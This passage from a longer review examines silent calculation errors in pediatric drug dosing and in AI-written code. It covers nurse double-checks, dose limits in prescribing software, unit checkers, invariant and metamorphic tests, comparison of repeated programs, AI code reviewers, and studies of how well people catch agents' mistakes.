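*Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 nurses from children's and neonatal wards with three language models in the summer of 2024. Both groups answered the same nine written questions. One asked how many mL of dipyrone, a painkiller, to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg per kg from a bottle containing 1.25 g in 5 mL. The dose is 100 mg and the liquid contains 250 mg per mL, so the answer is 0.4 mL. Forgetting to convert grams to milligrams would cause a thousandfold error.

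The nurses averaged 93.1%. GPT-4o and a Claude model answered all nine questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got six right. Levin and colleagues call the Claude model 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others, but they describe it as two months old and GPT-4o as three, which fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

All three models are long out of date, and nine questions are too few to measure a low error rate. A model that fails on one question in ten would still have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of answering all nine correctly. The models also answered directly instead of writing a reusable program.

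The nurses' score is also weak evidence of how they perform at the bedside. They made mistakes on about 7% of the written questions, while the Spanish nurses without the app got about half of their doses at least slightly wrong. The written test supplied every number, and the nurses taking it didn't have to use a syringe, dilute a drug or hurry.

### A second nurse's check

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), then England's national body for investigating patient safety, distinguished two kinds of check. In an independent check, each nurse works without information from the other. In a primed check, they work together or one suggests what the other should find.

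HSIB's *Weight-based medication errors in children* describes a case in which repeated checks failed. A four-year-old girl who weighed 15.2 kg needed 100 units per kg of dalteparin, a blood thinner. The doctor correctly calculated 1,520 units and rounded this to 1,500. He then selected a ready-filled syringe of 15,000 units in the prescribing software, intending to change the dose, but forgot to do so.

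A pharmacist thought the dose seemed high and looked it up, but noticed only the "15" and approved it. Several nurses then questioned the dose. Each time, a colleague told them that pharmacy had approved it or pointed to the doctor's note in the software, "as per discussion with haematology". The specialists had in fact agreed on 100 units per kg. Nurses twice looked up the drug and saw that the dose was too high, but still trusted the earlier approvals. The girl received five overdoses in one weekend and had a new bleed in the brain. The nurse who found the error had noticed that the box was an adult strength and later worked out the dose herself.

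People repeatedly remarked on this error, so it was not silent. The checks failed because they depended on one another. Four people who each miss 20% of errors independently would together miss only 0.16% (0.2⁴), but if the last three trust the first, the four would still miss 20%.

Research has not established that double-checking reduces errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 systematic review that found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. Across observational studies, nurses did between about 50% and almost 100% of the checks their hospitals required.

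The most detailed evidence comes from Westbrook and colleagues, who observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Nurses nearly always did the required double-checks but rarely did them independently. IVTEAM's *Double checking and medication administration errors* reports that primed (non-independent) checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing errors or their severity. Each primed check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) adds that errors were fewer and milder when nurses double-checked without being required to. This may be because voluntary checks are more thorough, or because careful nurses do more of them.

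An older comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with a double check and 2.98 with a single check, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 medications to prevent one error. But Li and colleagues' observers counted 561 errors per 1,000 doses. Even allowing for different definitions of an error, the older comparison probably missed most errors, so it can't show how many the second check prevented.

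Simulations help explain why second checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues, 2019), nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and accepted it. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving opioids, found that participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, and only 48% checked the dose.

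Surveys are harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units, found that 27% had no second check of drug preparation. Compared with units that checked everything, units that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, but units with no check did not differ significantly. If the checks explained the difference, units without any should have been the most likely to report frequent errors, so the results may partly reflect how willing staff were to report them.

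Even a careful check can miss an error made before the step where the check begins. HSIB distinguishes between checking that a prepared drug matches the prescription and verifying that the prescription itself is right. A nurse who only compares the syringe with a mistaken order for 15,000 units will find that they match and miss the error.

### Limits in prescribing software and pumps

A colleague's reassurance does not affect software that compares a dose with a stored limit, but this check works only if the hospital has set suitable limits. In a 2019 study described in The Pharmaceutical Journal, seven prescribing systems at 22 NHS hospital trusts allowed 90.7% of incorrect test orders for children without an alert. The same system can behave differently in two hospitals because each hospital configures its own.

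British software still lacked basic protections in April 2026, when the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) published *Safe and effective dose management in electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems*. The college called for software that calculates doses from a child's weight, applies limits from the national children's formulary and hides adult doses. It concluded that "nothing has materially changed" for doctors and patients since HSIB's investigation.

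Dose limits have to account for weight because hospitals treat children weighing from 0.5 to 100 kg. The correct total dose of a drug given at the same dose per kg can therefore vary by a factor of 200, or 2.3 powers of ten. By the range-check formula given earlier, a single limit in milligrams for all children would miss about 57% of tenfold errors. A limit per kg would catch far more. The girl's 15,000 units would be an ordinary amount for an adult, but for her it came to 987 units per kg, almost ten times the recommended dose.

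A limit per kg can't catch a wrong weight. If the record lists an 8 kg child as 17.6 kg, the software divides a 0.176 mg dose of epinephrine by that weight and gets 0.01 mg per kg. The dose passes even though it is 2.2 times the correct dose. To catch the error, the software would need to check the weight against the child's age separately.

Studies of electronic prescribing usually measure the whole system rather than its dose limits. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* covers 15 studies of how electronic prescribing affects medication errors in children. Nine found significant reductions. Four found reductions and two found small increases, but these six results could be due to chance. Some of the benefit probably comes from replacing handwriting. A 2024 observational study, summarised in IVTEAM's *Medication administration errors in children*, found 45% fewer harmful administration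 errors with an electronic system than with paper charts. But the electronic system was also a risk factor for errors overall, so it may have prevented serious errors while adding minor ones.

Staff can also override a limit that works. In the Toronto review, overridden pump alerts often contributed to tenfold errors, and the UCSF staff dismissed the alerts about the antibiotic dose. But such cases don't show how often staff override alerts, because they leave out every alert that staff were right to dismiss.

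People get used to dismissing alerts when most of them are false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders contain a tenfold error, and a limit flags all 10 along with 2% of the correct orders. Of the roughly 210 alerts, 95% would be false. If staff override 90% of all alerts without looking closely, they will usually be right, but about 9 of the 10 tenfold errors will get through. A stricter limit would catch more small errors but also produce more false alerts.

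### When a program repeats the error

A nurse who misplaces a decimal point usually endangers one patient, but a faulty dosing program makes the same mistake for every patient whose data reach the faulty line, as the Omnipod app could whenever someone typed a dose that began with a decimal point. Single mistakes could affect many children even before AI systems wrote any code. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* cites a British review of 81 medication incidents between 1993 and 2000 that involved at least 1,144 children, an average of at least 14 per incident.

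The average error rate does not show whether errors are spread across hospitals or concentrated in one. Suppose each of 100 hospitals gives 10,000 doses. If staff miscalculate 1% of doses, each hospital has about 100 errors, spread among different patients and drugs. If each hospital instead uses its own program, and one of the 100 programs gets every dose wrong by the same factor, the total is the same but all 10,000 errors occur in one hospital. Comparing patients' doses within that hospital would not reveal the problem. A second nurse could find the error by calculating a dose by hand, but not by using the same program.

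A fault that affects every dose does leave other signs, such as a pharmacy running out of a drug twice as fast as usual. Many faults are narrower, like the wrong kidney-function constant that MedCalc-Bench's code used only for men. The number of patients affected is then

doses per day × share of doses that reach the fault × days until someone notices

If a program calculates 200 doses a day and a fault affects 5% of them, it would produce 300 wrong doses in a 30-day month. A hospital that checked ten random doses by hand before relying on the program would have a 60% chance of finding no error (0.95¹⁰). It would do better to choose test patients who cover each rule in the program, including the lightest and heaviest children and those just above and below every cut-off.

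## Tests of automated checks

An automated check that relies on the work it is checking can repeat the mistake, as can a second nurse who relies on the first nurse's work. Every check compares a program with something else, such as the rules for combining units, a physical law, a known answer or another program. The choice of comparison determines which errors the check can detect.

A check's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that point to real errors.

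### Unit checkers

A unit checker tracks the unit of each quantity in a program and rejects calculations that combine units wrongly. It stores each unit as a list of powers. With length, mass and time in that order, metres are (1, 0, 0), seconds are (0, 0, 1) and metres per second are (1, 0, −1). Multiplying two quantities adds their powers. The checker allows two quantities to be added, subtracted or compared only if their powers are identical.

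A vehicle that starts at the 10-metre mark and drives at 5 metres per second for 2 seconds ends up at 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 metres. A program that leaves out the speed calculates 10 + 2 = 12, which looks just as plausible. The checker rejects this addition because it compares the units of the two terms and finds metres, (1, 0, 0), and seconds, (0, 0, 1). *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives a similar example from mechanics. The compiler, which translates the program before it runs, accepts force minus mass times acceleration but rejects force minus mass times velocity.

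Many factor errors pass this check. An account with $1,000 and 5% interest should earn $50 a year. If the data store the rate as 5 and the formula expects 0.05, the program returns $5,000. A percentage has no dimension, so both versions multiply dollars by a plain number and get dollars. The checker also accepts a wrong coefficient in the right unit, such as 0.7 mg/dL instead of 0.9 in a kidney-function formula, and a dollar total that counts an order twice.

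A checker can catch more errors if its labels include the size of the unit. Taylor and colleagues' checker stores the base-10 logarithm of the multiplier, which is 0 for metres and −2 for centimetres, so it rejects the ArduPilot subtraction that mixed the two. It gets some units from the definitions of the messages drones exchange. For other variables, it runs the drone in a simulator and looks for variables whose values track a known quantity. If a variable called `target_altitude` keeps matching the altitude the simulated drone eventually reaches, the checker treats the two as having the same unit.

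This method found 14 previously unknown errors in two widely used drone programs. Some errors involved the point of reference instead of the unit. In one, the program assumed that an obstacle's angle was measured relative to the drone's body, but the message could give it relative to something else, such as the sensor.

Taylor and colleagues avoided manual labels because programmers rarely write them. In *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017) examined 213 open-source robot systems and found that only three used a common units library. Their checker took its units from message formats that many robots share. Labelling 246 quantities in those formats took three to four days, and the checker could then analyse all 213 systems, about 934,000 lines of code, in under two hours. It found inconsistencies in 11% of the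 systems.

The researchers inspected every alarm. Of the 46 that the checker marked high-confidence, 40 (87%) were real inconsistencies, compared with 64 of the 171 low-confidence alarms (37%). Many of the false alarms came from plain numbers in the code. If a program multiplies a speed by 10,000, the checker can't determine whether that number has a unit. Recall is unknown because nobody has a full list of the unit errors in those systems.

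A real unit inconsistency doesn't always produce a wrong number. Of the 40 confirmed high-confidence alarms, 33 concerned a variable that held different units at different points or a unit other than the documented one, which is risky but sometimes harmless. The other seven concerned code that added or compared quantities in different units. In one system, a distance calculation added metres to square metres, and the developers fixed it as soon as the researchers asked about it.

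In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues inspected 180 unit mismatches that another checker had reported in robot code. Only a minority were ordinary programming mistakes, such as typing `dth` (a change in angle) instead of `vth` (a rate of turning). Many were deliberate. Programs for two-wheeled robots often combine a forward speed in metres per second with a turning rate in radians per second to set the speed of each wheel. The units don't match, but robotics courses teach this shortcut. If a checker flags it every time, developers will learn to ignore the alarms, as hospital staff do with dose alerts.

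Labeling variables with their units by hand would leave less to guess, but people often choose the wrong unit. In *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, 97 developers chose units for variables in robot code that they had not seen before. They were right 51% of the time, and each correct label took about two minutes. Developers labeling their own code would presumably be right more often. In the study, accuracy rose when developers were shown one correct suggestion and fell when the suggestion was wrong. Showing three suggestions kept the benefit without the harm, so a tool that proposes units should probably offer several.

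Software can also infer the labels. *Precise inference of expressive units of measurement types* describes a checker that worked on 234,000 lines of Java from eight scientific projects and found unit errors that a units library had missed.

Language models offer another way to produce labels. Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* (2026), from a software security firm, applies the rules of physics to financial programs on blockchains. Adding a distance to a time doesn't give a speed, and a price in ether is likewise not a price in dollars. The firm then built a tool for Anthropic's Claude Code, which Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) describes. The tool works in four steps:

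1. One agent lists the basic units in the program, such as each currency or token.
2. Other agents label variables and calculations with those units.
3. The tool carries the labels between functions and files, and tries to repair labels that were only guesses.
4. It reports places where the labels don't match.

Trail of Bits tested the tool on unit mismatches that its auditors had found in unpublished work. The tool had a recall of 93%, averaged over ten runs per program, while a prompt that asked for bugs had a recall of 50%. Both used a language model, so the gain came from asking the model to name the units instead of asking it to find mistakes. But Trail of Bits was testing its own product and did not report the number of mismatches. It also did not report the precision, so the tool may produce many false alarms.

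A check of this kind could have caught Moonwell's error, because a price in ether and a price in dollars would have had different labels. But the check would have missed the error if a model had labelled the feed as a price in dollars because the code used it as one.

### Invariants and metamorphic tests

An invariant is a relation that every correct result must satisfy. For example, the total energy of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction must stay constant. In suitable units, the weight's position is cos t and its velocity is −sin t, so the sum of their squares, which is proportional to the energy, is always 1. A faulty simulation in which the bounces keep growing fails this test.

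If the simulation runs 1% too fast, with position cos(1.01t) and velocity −sin(1.01t), it still passes the check because the sum of squares is exactly 1. But after 50 bounces the weight is at the top when it should be at the bottom. A simulation in which the weight never moves also passes, because its energy doesn't change either.

Rushdi's *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reported these kinds of failure in six frontier models that solved equations of motion. A conservation check caught solutions that blew up, but it missed phase drift, in which a solution runs ahead of or behind the true one, and it could accept trivial solutions. Rushdi therefore added a step-consistency check, which tests whether each small step obeys the equation. The fast simulation in the spring example fails this check because its position changes 1% more per step than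 its stated velocity allows.

Within each model, the step-consistency score ranked solutions in nearly the same order as their true errors, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 means an identical order). This is strong evidence that the score is informative, but it doesn't give a detection rate, which depends on the cutoff a user chooses for rejecting solutions. The models seem to have produced the numbers directly instead of writing programs, so the mix of failures in generated code may differ.

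When Rushdi told the models to preserve the conserved quantities, some produced solutions that preserved them but were still wrong. An invariant is therefore more useful as a check if the model writing the code wasn't told to preserve it.

Both of Rushdi's checks also assume the equation is correct. If a program sets a spring's stiffness to twice its real value and the check uses the same value, every step will be consistent.

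Metamorphic tests change an input in a way that has a known effect on the output, then compare the two outputs. They don't require a conserved quantity or a known correct answer. Each test below can expose a fault from an earlier example, or a similar one, but would miss another.

| Change to the input | Expected effect | Fault that it exposes | Fault that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the patient's weight | Dose doubles | A fixed amount added to every dose | Pounds taken as kilograms |
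| Enter the same weight in pounds, then in kilograms | Dose stays the same | A missing conversion | A wrong dose per kilogram |
| Double the price of ether | Dollar price of cbETH doubles | Moonwell's missing multiplication | A wrong ratio of cbETH to ether |
| Split one shipment into two parcels | Total value of orders stays the same | The $200 order counted twice | Orders from the wrong year |
| Double a man's creatinine from 1 to 2 mg/dL | Kidney estimate falls to 44% | A wrong exponent | The wrong constant for men |

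Doubling the weight doesn't reveal the pounds error because a constant multiplier cancels out of the ratio of the two outputs. If the program returns k times the right dose, that ratio is (k × 5 × 2w) / (k × 5 × w) = 2 for any k. The graphene researcher's test of gas speeds failed for the same reason. Such a test can reveal a factor error only if it changes the input that the program ignores or converts wrongly.

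The expected effect can also be wrong. Many drugs have a maximum dose, so doubling the weight of a 60 kg patient may correctly leave the dose unchanged. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to write these relations. Few studies have measured how many faults they catch in AI-written numerical code.

Convergence tests apply the same idea to simulations. A program that divides space into a grid should become more accurate as the grid gets finer. Halving the grid spacing roughly halves the error of a first-order method and cuts the error of a second-order method to about a quarter. *CodePDE* (2025) used this test on equation solvers written by 16 language models. On the hardest problem, the equations for compressible fluid flow, an average of 60.5% of solvers failed.

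GPT-4o mini had a failure rate of 8.6%, mainly because it used simple first-order methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 attempted more accurate methods and failed somewhat more often. A low failure rate can therefore reflect the choice of a simple method as well as careful coding. These figures also measure how many solvers failed the test, not what share of faulty solvers it caught. If a program's results are compared only with its own result on the finest grid, a program that solves the wrong equation can converge perfectly to the wrong answer.

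### Comparison with known answers

Running a program on a case with a known answer can expose any kind of error that affects that case. Between June and August 2026, Padhi used this check throughout a project on mathematical counting problems, reported in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026). Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code, and Padhi ran it and decided how to test it. Comparison with an independently known quantity exposed every error that Padhi lists, and reading the code exposed none.

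One program stopped a calculation too early because it used a wrong limit. Its output was correct up to about the 104th term and wrong after that, so tests on small cases passed. Padhi noticed the fault only when trying to fit a single formula to the full sequence.

In another program, rounding in a division turned every number in a matrix into noise, and the program then reported that the equations had no solution. This was believable because many of the project's searches had none. The check itself can also be faulty. One test dropped the fractional parts of a correct formula's coefficients and then reported that the formula didn't fit the data.

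A sign error produced two days of slightly wrong output. The output was off by exactly twice a known term, which pointed to the cause, because adding a term that should be subtracted shifts the result by twice that term. Other errors, such as mixed-up units, also change results by recognizable amounts. A result 2.2 times too large suggests that the code confused pounds with kilograms, and one 4.45 times too small suggests that it confused pound-force with newtons.

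Padhi began requiring each new tool to first reproduce the answer to a solved problem. This exposed a mathematics library that failed on the examples in its own documentation. In another part of the project, Claude had derived a result in five steps. Each step had been compared only with the one before, which could not have revealed an error that the steps shared. A 20-line script then compared the final formula with seven values known from other work, and all seven matched.

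Reading reportedly found nothing, but Padhi had taken only one university course in multivariable calculus, and an expert might have noticed some of the faults. The report also lists only a sample of the errors Padhi found, and it omits any that the comparisons missed. It therefore supports checking code against known answers, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of errors this method catches.

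Matching a few known values is weak evidence that the other values are correct. In the same project, a pattern that held for five consecutive values failed at the sixth. Known cases also tend to be the simple ones. A hospital can work out doses by hand for only some combinations of age, weight and kidney function. The audits of MedCalc-Bench showed that reference answers can also be wrong.

### Disagreement among repeated programs

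If the correct answer is unknown, a user can ask a model to write the program several times and compare the programs' outputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) based a measure called incoherence on this idea in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, presented at the AI conference AAAI. Incoherence is the chance that two programs, generated independently for the same task, return different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Error is the chance that one such program returns the wrong output on such an input.

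When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If I is the incoherence and E the error, then

I ≤ E + E = 2E, so E ≥ I / 2

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence, but it can be much higher. In the shop example, the correct answer is $600, the value of the shipped orders. If a model's programs return $600 nine times out of ten and $800 otherwise, two of them disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). With an incoherence of 18%, the minimum error is 9%, close to the true 10%. If the programs instead return $800 nine times out of ten and $600 otherwise, the incoherence and the minimum error are the same, but the true error is 90%.

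Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 and earlier on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which ran on 1,000 generated inputs. Among the tasks where at least some outputs were wrong, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. The check flags a task when its programs disagree, but it doesn't identify the faulty program.

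The argument above that the check produces no false alarms holds only if a task has one right answer and the comparison ignores harmless rounding differences. If the user doesn't specify whether a weight is in pounds or kilograms, two programs can give different results even though both follow the request. Such an alarm is still useful because it shows what the user needs to clarify.

More programs made the check more sensitive, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP:

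| Programs per task | Share of faulty tasks detected | Cost for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

Running the programs on 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised detection from 68% to 74%. Making the model's choices more random raised it more, from 54% to 81%, probably because the model then tried more interpretations of the task.

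Programs that agreed were not always correct. On tasks where all ten programs agreed on every comparison, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of the remaining error may come from unclear task descriptions or faulty reference answers. The rest comes from programs that share a mistake, as the Moorfields runs did when they all dropped the same 184 eyes.

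### Shared errors and independent reimplementation

Suppose two programs are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If r is the correlation between their errors and p the error rate of each, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The table shows what happens if two wrong programs always return the same wrong number, which is the worst case for a comparison.

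| Correlation | Both wrong | Both right | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |

If the errors are independent, agreement cuts the risk from 10% to about 1%. If their correlation is 0.5, agreement removes less than half of the risk, and if they are perfectly correlated, it removes none.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Each version ran on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest were correct on more than 99% of the cases. Yet there were 1,255 difficult cases on which at least two versions failed, far more than independent errors would have produced.

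Different language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

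A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so the 60% doesn't apply directly to code. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) found that different models made the same types of error in web applications. That is weaker evidence, because two errors of the same type can produce different outputs. A closer example is the finance task in which seven agents gave the same wrong number.

An independent reimplementation, a second program written without sight of the first, can still expose many errors. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites Les Hatton's experiments from the 1990s, in which separately written programs for the same algorithms agreed to six significant figures at first and to only one by the end. Without the other programs, users of any one of them would have had little reason to doubt its output. However, the comparison couldn't show which program was right.

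The second program is more useful if it uses a different method. In one part of the combinatorics project, Padhi looked for a starting position in the game of Chomp with three winning first moves. A program found one, a second calculation that organised the positions differently found it again, and a separately written program confirmed it. Elsewhere, two ways of estimating a constant relied on different assumptions and agreed to about eleven decimal places. An earlier estimate, which used one method on less data, had looked settled but was wrong from the eighth digit.

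Comparing two separately written programs doesn't reveal an error in the description they both start from. If a data file labels weights in pounds as kilograms, programs written by two companies' models will agree on a dose 2.2 times too high.

### AI models as reviewers

A second model can also read the code and report faults without running it. Samsonau built a reviewer for scientific Python programs that uses a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the user's own computer. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, helped prepare the reviewer's 66 questions, each about one kind of mistake. The small model answers each question separately, taking one to two and a half minutes per file. The user then decides what to fix.

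Most of the questions concern methods, not arithmetic. One is whether a program calculates an average from all of its data before setting some aside to test a prediction. Doing so is also a silent quantitative error, because the test data then influence the prediction and make it look more accurate than it is.

The test of recall used 50 short programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with 148 planted faults. The reviewer found 85% of the faults, and 58% of its alarms were correct (its precision). On code from published papers, precision was 62% for a set that Samsonau had used to improve the questions and 54% for a fresh set. For the most serious faults, only 5 of 21 alarms were confirmed (24%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged these alarms, so errors that it shares with the reviewer could have affected the results.

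Another test used data-science notebooks in which people had labelled the faults. The reviewer found every case where test data had influenced the preparation of the data, with a precision of 65%. It found only 18% of the cases where a program had used the same test data repeatedly, and none of the cases where the same records appeared in both the training and the test data. A reviewer can therefore have an overall recall of 85% and still miss nearly all errors of certain kinds.

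*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* tested whether 17 models could predict which floating-point faults would occur in 90 short C programs, with 1,130 sets of inputs. The best models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 27B, had overall F1 scores above 0.90. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The average over all 17 models was 0.83 for division by zero and 0.61 for cancellation. Division by zero is often visible in the code, whereas cancellation depends on the variables' values.

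The benchmark's reference answers came from a tool that monitors programs while they run. That tool and gpt-oss-120b disagreed on 86 cases, and the model was right on 28 of them. A model reviewer can therefore correct some of a runtime check's mistakes even if the model is less accurate overall. Defining each fault in the prompt and asking for an explanation raised Qwen 3 32B's score from 0.67 to 0.89.

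There is less evidence on unit and factor errors. The closest measurement comes from Trail of Bits, which used a general bug-finding prompt as a comparison and found half of the known unit mismatches with it. Copilot's failed review of the Moonwell change is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Detection rates by kind of error

Most studies give one detection rate for all the faults they tested, so many kinds of error have no rate of their own. Part of the reason is that classifying wrong outputs requires a judgement about what the program was meant to do, which is why *Unreliable in Practice?* left them out. For aggregation errors, the closest figure is RADAR's reduction in faulty joins and similar transformations, which isn't a detection rate.

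In the table, "cannot detect" means the check, by design, accepts a typical error of that kind. "No data" means the check could catch some errors of that kind, but none of the studies above measured how many.

| Kind of error | Unit checker | Invariant or metamorphic test | Known answer | Repeated programs | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 93% with labels from a language model | No data | No data | No data | 50% with a general prompt |
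| Factor without a unit | Cannot detect | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Aggregation | Cannot detect | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Boundary or filter | Cannot detect | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Coefficient or formula version | Cannot detect if the units match | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Sign | Cannot detect | No data | No data | No data | No data |
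| Floating-point cancellation | Cannot detect | No data | No data | No data | Average F1 of 0.61 |
| Several kinds together | No data | No data | No data | 66% to 69% of faulty tasks | 85% of planted faults, mostly in methods |

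## Human review and the rules that require it

Most organisations that use AI agents depend on people to catch the agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Several recent experiments have measured how well people catch such mistakes.

### Overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to oversee an agent as it wrote one function in each of six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a planted silent error in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

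Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%), but the rate varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Planted error | Fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Build a waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
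| Find each machine's current status | Kept the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Counted each member in only one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Used `<=` instead of `<`, which merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

Only the refund error produced a wrong sum of money, though the attendance error would distort any headcount based on the lists. The experiment did not measure numerical errors as a group, and a dozen people per task give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss an error. Still, 11 of 12 reviewers missed the boundary error, which was a single extra character. A similar error removed 184 eyes from the Moorfields analysis.

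Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed an error. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the error, but in 5 of those they failed to recognise it.

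The refund task shows why a general check is not enough. If a member pays $50 and gets $50 back, the total should be zero, but the faulty code returns $50. A test with a cancelled charge passes because the code correctly ignores cancellations, so the reviewer has to think of testing refunds specifically.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Anyone who finds an error also has to fix it, so the difference doesn't prove that slowing down helps. The share of silent errors fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

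Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. Their success rate on silent errors then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the gain.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, users of better models may miss a larger share of silent errors, because those models make fewer visible errors that would prompt reviewers to look closely.

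The 39% is lower than the 60% average in the spreadsheet inspections described earlier. The comparison is loose because the spreadsheet inspectors knew they were looking for errors, while these participants were trying to finish a task.

### Judging tests and labelled code

Reviewers could save time by reading an AI system's tests instead of all its code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) examined whether people can tell good tests from bad ones. An assertion, such as the Moonwell test that a price is above zero, is a line that stops a program if a stated condition is false. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions with assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

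The programmers correctly judged 74% of the valid assertions but only 49% of the invalid ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

In this study, an invalid assertion was one that rejects a correct result, which in practice would cause a false alarm. Silent errors get through when an assertion is valid but too weak, as Moonwell's was. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described the function, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of planted bugs it could detect. The study did not separate numerical faults from others.

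Telling reviewers that an AI system wrote the code may not help much either. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements suggested no closer reading. One file converted temperatures between units and contained planted faults. The researchers did not count the faults that reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time was useful.

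An AI system's review can also influence where human reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from comments by GPT-4. They kept 89% of the comments and concentrated on the lines mentioned in them. Starting from the comments increased the number of trivial problems they reported but not the number of serious ones, and it saved no time. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a better system would point to better places, but people might still neglect the lines it doesn't mention.

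### Checking data analyses

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared checking a query with writing one. Twenty people who knew SQL each answered 12 database questions. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote queries they could inspect and edit.

The tool's users were 31% faster per question but answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With ten people per group, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). One tool user's session also kept timing out, and without that user the tool group's score was 50%.

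Of the answers given with the tool, 28% were wrong but came from a query that ran and returned a plausible result, compared with 22% among people writing their own queries. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten tool users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in a name, so it also counted people called Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

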